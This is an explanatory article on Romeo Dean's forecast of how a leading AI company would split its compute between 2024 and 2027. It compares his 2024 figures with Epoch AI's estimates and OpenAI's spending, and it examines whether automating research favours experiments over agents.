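# Romeo Dean's projection of how leading AI labs split their compute

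## What does the forecast say a leading AI company will do with its compute?

AI companies have to divide a limited supply of specialised chips among training new models, testing research ideas, serving customers and other work. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected how the leading AI company would divide its chips between 2024 and the end of 2027. Dean expected the company to move a large part of them into research as AI systems took over the research work. Most of that added share would go to experiments, which would rise from 6% of the total in 2026 to 35% in the last quarter of 2027. Running the AI agents that request those experiments would take a much smaller share, rising from 4% to 6% over the same period.

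Romeo Dean studies chip production, chip use and the governance of computing power at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit funded mostly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. When the forecast came out in April 2025, he was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard. He had earlier been a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which Dean co-wrote. *AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research until, late in 2027, they far surpass human researchers. The scenario has a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending, which was written later. Five supplements explain the basis for the story's numbers. Four cover timelines, the speed of progress after the first superhuman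 systems, the goals of AI systems, and security. The fifth, on compute, supports two predictions in particular, according to the AI Futures Project's *Research* page: models trained with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants working inside a company by 2027. Both depend on how the company divides its chips, since the size of a training run and the number of assistants are each calculated from the company's total compute and the share assigned to that use.

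### Compute and its units

Compute means both the processing capacity of AI chips and the work they do. Chips vary widely in speed, so Dean converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used top-end AI chip of 2024. Nvidia's later B200 has about 2.5 times that performance, so it counts as 2.5 H100e. Dean leaves out chips less than roughly a quarter as efficient as the H100.

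The work itself comes in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle decimals. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second at the precision Dean uses, but real workloads keep a chip busy only part of the time, and for the company's yearly budget Dean assumes 30%. An average of 250,000 H100e over the whole of 2024 therefore comes to

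250,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP,

which Dean rounds to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the estimate that Kokotajlo and colleagues use, so the 2024 budget would have covered that run more than a hundred times over.

AI companies use chips for two broad kinds of work on a model, training and inference. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference runs a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer or a piece of code. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, roughly an internet's worth. The second stage, post-training, is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results.

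H100e are a better measure for training than for inference. They measure processing speed, but inference is often limited by how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory. Dean treats H100e as a good proxy for both, but uses memory bandwidth to work out how many agents the company could run.

### The six uses

Dean sorts the company's compute into six categories:

- Training runs cover the pre-training and post-training of the company's main models.
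- Synthetic data generation is inference whose output becomes training material. In the scenario, for example, OpenBrain has a model that writes Python well and obscure programming languages badly, and it generates training data in the obscure ones.
- Research experiments are trial runs that test ideas for better models, such as a change of architecture or a new training method.
- Research automation is inference spent on running AI agents that do the company's own research work. If an agent designs an experiment and launches it, the agent's thinking counts here, and the chips that the experiment occupies count under research experiments.
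- External deployment is inference spent on serving customers.
- Monitoring is inference by cheaper models that check what the other models take in and produce.

The table below shows Dean's projected shares as percentages of all the compute the company uses in each period. The two indented rows are percentages of training compute only, and together they add up to 100.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 (racing) |
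|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute in use (H100e) | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 7M | 9M | 12M | 15M |
| Training runs | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 27 | 22 | 20 |
| – pre-training, % of training runs | 60 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| – post-training, % of training runs | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Synthetic data generation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Research experiments | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |
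| Research automation | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| External deployment | 33 | 30 | 28 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 13 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Total internal (synthetic data, experiments and research automation) | 25 | 28 | 30 | 47 | 51 | 57 | 63 |

The six shares for each of the second and third quarters of 2027 add up to 99% because of rounding. Dean's internal totals for those quarters, 51% and 57%, are each one percentage point higher than the sum of the rows they combine, so using these totals brings each column to 100%.

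The "Total internal" row is easy to misread because it includes synthetic data, experiments and research automation but leaves out training runs, which are also internal. With training runs included, the company's own development work takes 65% of its compute in 2024 and 83% at the end of 2027.

Dean projects that training's share of the company's compute will halve, from 40% in 2024 to 20% in late 2027. The whole drop comes from pre-training, which falls from 24% of all compute (60% of the training share) to 1% (5% of the training share). Post-training rises from 16% of all compute to 19%. Pre-training shrinks because Dean expects the company to train one very large model in 2026 and then spend 2027 improving it.

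Dean also splits the internal total by purpose. In 2024, 95% of it goes to making models more capable and 5% to alignment, the work of getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. From 2026, the split is 97% to 3%. Because the internal total grows, alignment's share of all compute still rises slightly, from about 1.3% to 1.9%. Dean says in a footnote, apparently to this row, that the figure "spikes" in the slowdown ending.

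Dean estimates monitoring compute with a rule of thumb. He supposes that a model needing a tenth as much compute as the one it monitors checks about half of all the text, so monitoring uses a twentieth as much compute as customers and research agents together. This gives 1.7% of the company's compute for 2024, close to the 2% in the table, but about 1% for late 2027, where the table has 4%. Dean mentions that monitoring might extend to broader controls on AI systems in later years, which could explain the gap, but he gives no calculation for it.

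Others could reasonably draw the categories differently, and Dean himself has since done so. In 2025 he counted reinforcement learning under training runs. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many attempts at a task, which is inference, and Larsen and Dean (2026) count those attempts as internal inference in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes that AI companies publish audited figures on their use of compute. They also add a category for idle chips, such as spares and new machines not yet in use, and give it 7% in an illustrative example. The 2025 table has no such category, and its six uses account for all the compute.

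### The totals behind the shares

The compute of the company in the table grows so fast that a use can get much more of it even as its share falls. External deployment drops from 28% of the total in 2026 to 13% in late 2027, but its compute rises from about 1.1 million H100e to about 2 million. Over the same period, training runs go from 1.6 million to 3 million H100e. Research automation keeps nearly the same share but grows more than fivefold, from 160,000 to 900,000 H100e, and experiments grow more than twentyfold, from 240,000 to 5.25 million.

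Dean gets the totals by multiplying two projections from earlier in the supplement. The first is that the global stock of AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He estimates that chips will improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and that production, limited by advanced packaging and high-speed memory, will grow by a factor of 1.65. The second is that the leading company's share of the stock will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later, as investors concentrate their money on the few leading companies. Together, these projections imply that the company's compute will grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. For autumn 2027, Dean projects 80 million H100e worldwide, with the company using 18% of them, or a little over 14 million, which is close to the 15 million in the table.

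These are chips the company uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI rented its compute in 2024, mostly from Microsoft, and Dean expects the leading company to start building its own data centres only in late 2026.

Each 2027 column covers three months, while each earlier column covers a full year, so their totals for computation and spending aren't directly comparable. In the last quarter of 2027, the company can use about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, as much as in all of 2026. Its compute bill for that quarter is $45 billion, compared with $5.4 billion for all of 2024. The four quarterly bills for 2027 add up to $120 billion, but the supplement's later section on finances gives $100 billion for the same year. This mismatch suggests that the forecast's figures are rough.

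### How firm the numbers are

Dean labels each section of the supplement by status. He calls the two sections on supply, which cover how many chips the world will make and who will use them, "uncertain but informed", and the section on how a company divides its compute "a best guess not an informed forecast." This is partly because there is public information about chip makers' sales and cloud companies' spending, but little about how a company divides its chips internally. Dean had to infer even the 2024 column from a handful of reported figures about OpenAI.

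Dean bases the whole table on OpenAI. He assumes, as an illustration, that OpenAI still leads in 2027, but he says his "leading AI company" can represent any of the top one to three. A company with a different business could start from a quite different split.

The larger source of doubt is the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean writes that his sections on production and distribution stand fairly independently of it, and that everything after them depends far more on its rapid gains in capability. In the table, no share moves by more than five points from 2024 to 2026, so those columns amount to an estimate of OpenAI's position in 2024 and an assumption that little changes. Nearly all the movement comes in 2027. The columns for the first two quarters of that year assume AI systems that program better than the best human engineers. The third assumes systems that surpass human AI researchers, and the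 fourth assumes superintelligence and the scenario's "race" ending. Dean estimates that the AI systems speed up the company's research 4 times in the first quarter, 10 in the second, 50 in the third and 2,000 in the fourth.

His co-authors also put little weight on those dates. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last point in the story "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and most of the 2027 columns come after that point. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, but that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

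Dean's table puts the automation of coding in March 2027, but the group has since changed its forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a closely related milestone, when a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, as the middle of 2028. His median a few months earlier had been late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again. On these estimates, the automation that drives the 2027 columns would more likely than not come after 2027, which would also delay the shift towards experiments.

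## How did Dean arrive at the starting split for 2024, and does it hold up?

Dean started from the number of chips OpenAI had in 2024 and worked out how the company was probably using them. Dean inferred from reports of OpenAI's costs that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s over the year, reaching 460,000 by December. Later figures support the average but not the peak. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. That makes the average for 2024 about 245,000 if growth was even, or about 215,000 if it compounded. Epoch AI drew on OpenAI's own figures for its electrical capacity. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, gives these as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024.

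For five of the six uses, Dean gives a number of H100s and sometimes how long they ran. Averaged over twelve months, those chip counts should work out to the shares in his table. Most roughly do, but the count for training runs works out to far less than the share he lists.

| | Share in Dean's table | Average chips in Dean's explanation | Those chips as a share of 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 54,000 | 22% |
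| Synthetic data generation | 20% | 50,000 | 20% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 10,000 | 4% |
| Research automation | 1% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| External deployment | 33% | 75,000 | 30% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 5,000 (implied by the 2%) | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 195,000 | 78% |

About 55,000 chips, more than a fifth of the total, therefore have no stated use. Some may have been idle, but 46,000 of them are in the training row.

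### Training runs

Dean assumes that OpenAI made one attempt at a next-generation model in 2024, pre-training it on 100,000 H100s for four months. He adds reinforcement learning for reasoning and agentic tasks, on an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. He chose 100,000 because OpenAI seemed to have one cluster of about that size. The company rented its chips from at least three providers, and he doubted that the data centres were connected well enough for a larger run.

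At 35% utilization, four months of pre-training comes to about 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Dean gives 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which he says matches the rate at which OpenAI had scaled up its earlier models. The ratio of four months to two and a half is close to the 60/40 split between pre-training and post-training in his table.

The training Dean lists falls short of 40%. Using 100,000 chips for six and a half months is equivalent to using 54,000 for a year, or 22% of OpenAI's average of 250,000. The share would be exactly 40% if all 100,000 had been training for the whole year, so Dean may have forgotten to adjust for the months. He may also have had other training in mind that he did not list.

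### Synthetic data

The 20% for synthetic data represents 50,000 H100s running all year. Dean guesses that OpenAI mostly used them to have existing models attempt problems many times, then graded the attempts and kept the good ones to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3.

He illustrates this with a compute budget of 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and two models, GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main public model at the time, and Orion, a larger one that was still unreleased. Each time a language model runs, it can produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. Each run is called a forward pass and takes roughly two FLOP for each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Dean assumes that Orion has the equivalent of 2 trillion parameters and GPT-4o 200 billion, so 5 trillion passes of Orion and 500 trillion of GPT-4o take about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close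 to his budget. He also assumes that OpenAI kept every token Orion generated but only one in 16 from GPT-4o. That leaves 5 trillion tokens from Orion and about 30 trillion from GPT-4o, for a total of about 35 trillion.

Dean then says this would be enough text for about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of post-training on GPT-4o. His own rule for estimating training compute, six FLOP per parameter per token, gives less than half of that for a single pass through the data. The example still shows that 50,000 chips could have produced a useful quantity of text, but it is not evidence that OpenAI used them this way.

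### Experiments and agents

Dean says less about experiments. He expects that they were "a significant priority" and gives them an average of 10,000 H100s, or about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over the year, enough for a range of small and large tests of new architectures and training methods. He cites no report for this figure and doesn't check it, although experiments are the use he later projects to grow the most.

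Dean does check his figure for research automation, which in 2024 meant employees getting early access to models such as o1 and o3 to help with their work. He allots it 1,000 H100s, which he calculates could run Orion, or a reasoning model that needs similar compute, for 250 billion passes a year. Shared among 1,000 employees, that is roughly 800,000 tokens each per day. He divides this by eight to allow for the long reasoning such models produce before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, the remaining 100,000 tokens take about 1,000 seconds to generate, or 16 minutes per employee per day, which Dean considers reasonable.

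Dean's calculation understates the number of passes the chips could run by a factor of 20. The 1,000 chips supply about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a pass of a model with 2 trillion parameters takes about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, so they could run about 5 trillion passes. Each employee would then have more than five hours of generation a day. Sixteen minutes would need only about 50 chips at the same efficiency. The share is tiny either way, so the error barely affects the 2024 split, but the check does not support the 1% in the table.

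### Customers and monitoring

Dean had better evidence for external deployment. He estimates that OpenAI used 75,000 H100s to serve customers, and that these averaged only 10% utilization because customers' requests are hard to group efficiently. By his calculation, this comes to 800 trillion passes of GPT-4o in the year, or about 2 trillion tokens a day, counting both input and output.

Dean checks that figure against a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Dean assumes that output roughly tripled by the middle of the year, to 400 billion tokens a day, then quadrupled to 1.6 trillion as the reasoning models came out. He takes the average for the year as 1 trillion tokens a day and adds an equal amount for input, matching his original 2 trillion. If output rose in a straight line between his figures,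 the average would be closer to 0.6 trillion. But given how much else in the calculation is a guess, agreement to within a factor of two is decent support.

Dean's rule sets monitoring at a twentieth of the customer and agent shares combined, which rounds to the table's 2% in every year through 2026. In the first quarter of 2027, the rule gives 1.3%, but the table has 3%. By the last quarter, at the table's 4%, monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the work it covers, as if a model that needs a fifth of the compute were checking everything.

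### Epoch AI's estimate from OpenAI's bills

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, used spending figures for the same year that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024 and the press had reported. OpenAI rented its chips, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years".

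Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts, so the $1 billion is probably only part of what the research compute cost. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024. It then added this to the $3 billion for training, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates research from training. That gives about $5 billion for research and development, alongside about $2 billion for inference.

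Epoch AI and Dean nearly agree on the customer share. The rounded figures give 29% and the unrounded $1.8 billion gives 26%, compared with Dean's 33%. The result depends somewhat on the two-year assumption. Taking the $1 billion at face value would raise the customer share to 31%, while a four-year spread, which Epoch AI considers in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), would lower it to 20%.

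The $1.8 billion figure for OpenAI's inference spending is less certain and may be too low. It includes a projection for the last quarter of 2024. In November 2025 the writer Ed Zitron, in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, reported from leaked documents that the company spent $3.77 billion on inference with Microsoft in 2024, and that the quarterly bill rose from $547 million to $1.47 billion. If research and development cost $5 billion, customers would then account for 43% of the compute. A 2024 press summary, *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, also put the inference bill at about $4 billion. But a Microsoft spokesperson told the Financial Times that the leaked numbers "aren't quite right", according to Briefly's *OpenAI has spent $12B on inference with Microsoft*.

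Audited accounts later gave a figure in between. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2024, which should be largely inference, was $2.65 billion. Free users may explain part of the gap between this and the leaked figure. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, suspect that OpenAI counted the cost of serving them as marketing in the first half of 2025. The audited accounts show $1.11 billion of sales and marketing for 2024, against $300 million in earlier reports. If the difference is inference for free users, the total is nearly $3.5 billion, not far below the leaked figure.

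Serving customers therefore probably took between a quarter and a little over two-fifths of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and Dean's 33% is well within that range. The accounts are less useful for checking the rest of the split, because the $7.81 billion they show for research and development includes spending on things other than compute.

### Training runs and final training runs

The two estimates divide research and development very differently. Epoch AI found that the final training runs that produced released models cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion. In his table, Dean assigns 40% of all compute to training runs, which is 62% of research and development, and 4% of all compute to experiments.

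Epoch AI got its figure by listing the models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025 and estimating what each had cost to train. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that training it took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the others, it estimated the training FLOP and converted that into dollars. Epoch AI labeled the rest of the $5 billion "experiments" in the title of its analysis. That remainder includes synthetic data and models that OpenAI trained but never released, so it is much broader than Dean's research experiments category.

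Dean's category of training runs is also broader than final training runs. He divides it only into pre-training and post-training, so it could include abandoned attempts, unreleased models and large trial runs. Epoch AI's $500 million for final training runs is about 7% of OpenAI's whole compute bill. If final training runs also took 7% of the compute in Dean's table, the other 33 points of his training share, together with synthetic data, experiments and agents, would make up 89% of his research and development compute. Epoch AI's equivalent is 90%, so different definitions could, in principle, explain the whole difference.

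Dean's own explanation doesn't go quite that far. The pre-training run he describes appears to be the one for Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5. By his numbers, it used 13% of the year's chips, or a fifth of research and development compute, which is twice what Epoch AI estimates for all the released models together. Their estimates of the run's size are closer, with Dean's figure of about 12 million chip-days falling towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million.

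The gap is wider for post-training. Dean's two and a half months of reinforcement learning amount to about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's high estimate for the final training of all OpenAI's reasoning models up to early 2025 is less than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to Epoch AI, developers also typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024. Either most of the compute Dean assigned to reinforcement learning went to trial and error rather than final training, or he gave reinforcement learning too large a share.

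Other released models cannot account for the 46,000 unexplained chips in his training row either. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for each model, those other than GPT-4.5 add up to about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly half of what 46,000 chips can do in a year at 30% utilisation. If the 40% is right, much of it must have gone to trial runs or to models that OpenAI never released.

OpenAI's own categories give some reason to think Dean's 40% for training runs is about right. With the research item doubled, and before Epoch AI combined the categories, training was 44% of the bill, research 29% and inference 26%. Dean's other shares are 25% for his three internal uses and 33% for customers. His training row seems to correspond to what OpenAI calls training, though it's unclear what OpenAI includes in that. The bills don't show how the research money divides between synthetic data and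 experiments, so Dean's 20% and 4% for these remain guesses.

Evidence from two smaller companies suggests that OpenAI's low share for final training runs was not unique to that company or year. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied Epoch AI's method to MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on research and development compute over a year, and 12.3% of the $216 million Z.ai spent, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI.

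MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate as between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes those models' development costs. Companies behind the frontier might spend less on experiments, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

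They also caution that a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training, because experiments leave chips idle between runs and some jobs fail. This matters less for the comparison with Dean, whose 2024 shares count chips. A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so Epoch AI's dollars and Dean's chips measure much the same thing.

The forecast's main prediction depends heavily on whether trial runs count as training or as experiments. Counting the 46,000 unexplained training chips as experiments would raise experiments' share of compute in 2024 from 4% to about 22%. The projected rise to 35% by late 2027 would then be about 1.6-fold instead of nearly ninefold.

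## Why does automating research mean more compute for experiments than for agents?

Dean expects AI agents to make research labour so plentiful that the company runs short of chips to test their ideas. Adding more agents would worsen the shortage, because they use chips that experiments need. He therefore holds the agents at 6% of compute throughout 2027, while the share for experiments rises seven percentage points every quarter, from 14% to 35%. The steps are so even that Dean probably drew a straight line instead of calculating each quarter separately.

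Multiplying his shares by the company's total compute gives these amounts, in millions of H100e:

| | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 | Growth from 2026 to Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.89 | 3.36 | 5.25 | 22× |
| Research automation | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 5.6× |
| Synthetic data generation | 0.80 | 1.89 | 2.07 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 4.1× |
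| Training runs | 1.60 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 2.64 | 3.00 | 1.9× |
| External deployment | 1.12 | 1.40 | 1.71 | 2.16 | 1.95 | 1.7× |
| Monitoring | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 7.5× |

Every use of compute has more chips at the end of 2027 than in 2026, although external deployment loses some in the last quarter. The company gains 11 million H100e, of which 46% goes to experiments and 7% to agents. Experiments use one and a half times as much compute as the agents in 2026 and nearly six times as much by the end of 2027.

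### Where the experiments' share comes from

Between 2026 and late 2027, the share of the company's compute used for training runs falls by 20 percentage points, and the share used for serving customers falls by 15. Of those 35 points, 29 go to experiments and two each go to agents, synthetic data and monitoring.

Training's share falls because Dean expects no large pre-training run in 2027 once the company has finished its biggest model, which the scenario calls Agent-2. In a footnote, he expects training compute to stay constant in absolute terms while new chips go to agents and experiments. This is partly for security, since spreading post-training over more data centres would mean copying the model's parameters to more places. In his table, however, training compute grows from 2.1 million to 3 million H100e during 2027.

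Dean expects customers' share of compute to fall because he thinks the company will delay releasing its best models, which it can use to speed up its own research. He also suggests that the company may sell corporate customers early access to sensitive capabilities, such as agents for cyber defence, at high prices, which would let it earn more from fewer chips.

Synthetic data becomes more important along with post-training, so its share rises from 20% to 27% at the start of 2027. Dean writes that it will reach about 30%, but in his table it falls back to 22% by the third quarter. He gives no reason for the fall.

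### What 6% buys

A small share of the company's chips can run a very large number of agents. Dean assumes the company runs them on an inference chip of its own design, with 100 times the processing performance and 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. In a forum comment posted as romeo, he said the scenario's rapid progress creates "urgent demand" for such chips and for experiment compute.

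Bandwidth matters because a chip has to read the whole model to produce each token. Copies on the same chip share that read, but the chip also has to read a stored record of the text each copy is working on. Adding copies therefore raises the chip's total output but slows each copy down.

Dean works out both extremes for a model with 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 of these chips. To run as many copies as possible, he puts the whole model on each chip, where it takes up 5 of the 17.8 terabytes of memory. He reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the copies' records. A record of 20,000 tokens takes 25 gigabytes, so each chip has room for 440 copies, and the 1,000 chips run 440,000. For every token, the chip reads 16 terabytes at 720 terabytes a second, so each copy produces 45 tokens a second.

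To make the copies fast, Dean spreads the model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. The ten chips read about 5.3 terabytes per token at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy produces about 1,350 tokens a second. At that rate, the 1,000 chips run 1,000 copies. Each is 30 times as fast as a slow copy, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens as the slow copies do.

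Dean's forecast uses a point in between. In the first quarter of 2027, the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on about 4,000 of the chips. His assumptions give this result if each group of four chips serves 300 copies. By the last quarter, the company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second on 10,000 of the chips, helped by better algorithms that shrink the model to 2 trillion parameters. Dean's summary gives higher figures for the same 6% of compute (about 1 million copies at 500 words a second), and he does not explain the difference.

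*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, based on how much text models produced on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, and allows for a tenfold error either way. At that rate, the agents in Dean's projection would do about 12 million days of research work every day in early 2027, if they were as good as human experts. Even the low end of the range is more than a million days, whereas leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

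Experiment compute remains scarce relative to labour, even after the shift towards experiments. In the last quarter of 2027, the company has about 9 H100e of experiment compute for each copy. That is slightly less than the 10 H100s for each of the 1,000 employees in Dean's 2024 example, and the copies work much faster than people. If the company swapped the shares of compute for experiments and agents, it would have 3.5 million copies with about a quarter of an H100e each.

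### Can research labour replace experiments?

Abundant labour alone does not justify giving most of the new compute to experiments. Agents might make up for running fewer experiments by designing them better or by guessing more accurately which ideas will work. The company might then do best to give agents more compute as they improve.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and experiment compute are substitutes, and a company should spend a growing share on whichever is getting cheaper. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the growing share should go to the other one. In the standard model with a constant σ, the best split is

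experiment compute ÷ agent compute = c × A<sup>1−σ</sup>,

where c is a constant and A is the amount of research labour that one chip supplies when it runs agents. Better agents raise A. That increases the ratio if σ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if σ is exactly 1, and reduces it if σ is above 1.

In Dean's table, the ratio rises 3.9-fold between 2026 and the end of 2027. If better agents are the cause, σ must be below 1. A would have to rise about 15-fold if σ is 0.5, and about 90-fold if σ is 0.7. The formula leaves out human researchers. As agents take over their work, the agents' share should rise for a time, which may be why Dean raises it from 4% to 6%.

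Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

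But the largest training runs also grew, and tests of new methods may have to grow with them. In a second model, Whitfill and Wu therefore measure experiments by the number of largest-size training runs a company could run on its research compute. The cost of such a run rose faster than wages, and they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

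The first estimate supports spending more on agents and the second supports spending more on experiments, but neither is firm. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Their second model measures experiments by this ratio, so it assumes that the number of experiments a company could run never changed. With a different method of calculating compute prices, the first estimate of σ falls to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements.

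Dean's shift makes most sense if a shortage of large experiments limits research. In 2026, the company in his projection has about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for experiments, an eighth of what it takes to train Agent-2. In 2027, it has about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup>, enough for one and a half training runs of that size.

Tom Davidson argued against a tight bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published in the same month as Dean's forecast. He was responding to an argument from Epoch AI that used a σ of 0.7, taken from a study of American manufacturing. If labour and compute matter equally, that value caps AI software progress at about six times its current speed, however many agents a company runs. Davidson considers any cap below ten times implausible. He argues that AI researchers can run smaller experiments or stop them early,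 which has no equivalent in a factory, and that the manufacturing estimates cover hiring more workers but not making them smarter or faster. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. He points out that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, which he uses to challenge the view that only those experiments count.

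Even so, Davidson thinks labour and compute are probably mild complements, with σ between about 0.83 and 1. His view supports the direction of Dean's shift but makes its size harder to explain. With σ at 0.83, each chip's worth of agents would have to supply about 3,500 times as much research labour by the end of 2027 as in 2026.

A lower σ would explain the split more easily, but it would conflict with the speed of research Dean expects. With compute fixed, a σ of 0.83 caps progress at about 30 times its current speed, and a lower σ makes the cap lower. Dean projects that AI systems will speed up research 2,000 times by the last quarter of 2027, while experiment compute grows only 22-fold from 2026. For both to hold, the company would have to learn far more from each unit of experiment compute.

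*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and a third on researchers. If σ were exactly 1, this split would stay the same after agents replaced the researchers. Dean projects that experiments and agents together will use 41% of a company's compute in late 2027. Agents would get a third of that, or about 14% of the company's compute, instead of the 6% he projects.

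Much of the disagreement is about whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones, as Josephson notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI about the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. Small tests could easily miss their value. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research could improve these methods. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

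OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives Dean's projection some support. It says that compute already limits the company's research and "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish". But there is little data for testing the size of the shift he projects. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found almost no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research, apart from OpenAI's report of rapid growth from an undisclosed base. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves the division of compute among its uses to future work.

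Companies could narrow the uncertainty themselves. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

### What would raise the agents' share?

If labour and experiments are complements, anything that makes agents need more compute should increase their share of it. Dean's agents need little compute partly because of the projected in-house chip, which has twice the bandwidth of an H100 for the same processing performance. If the company had to use H100s, and bandwidth were the only limit, the same output from agents would take about 12% of its compute.

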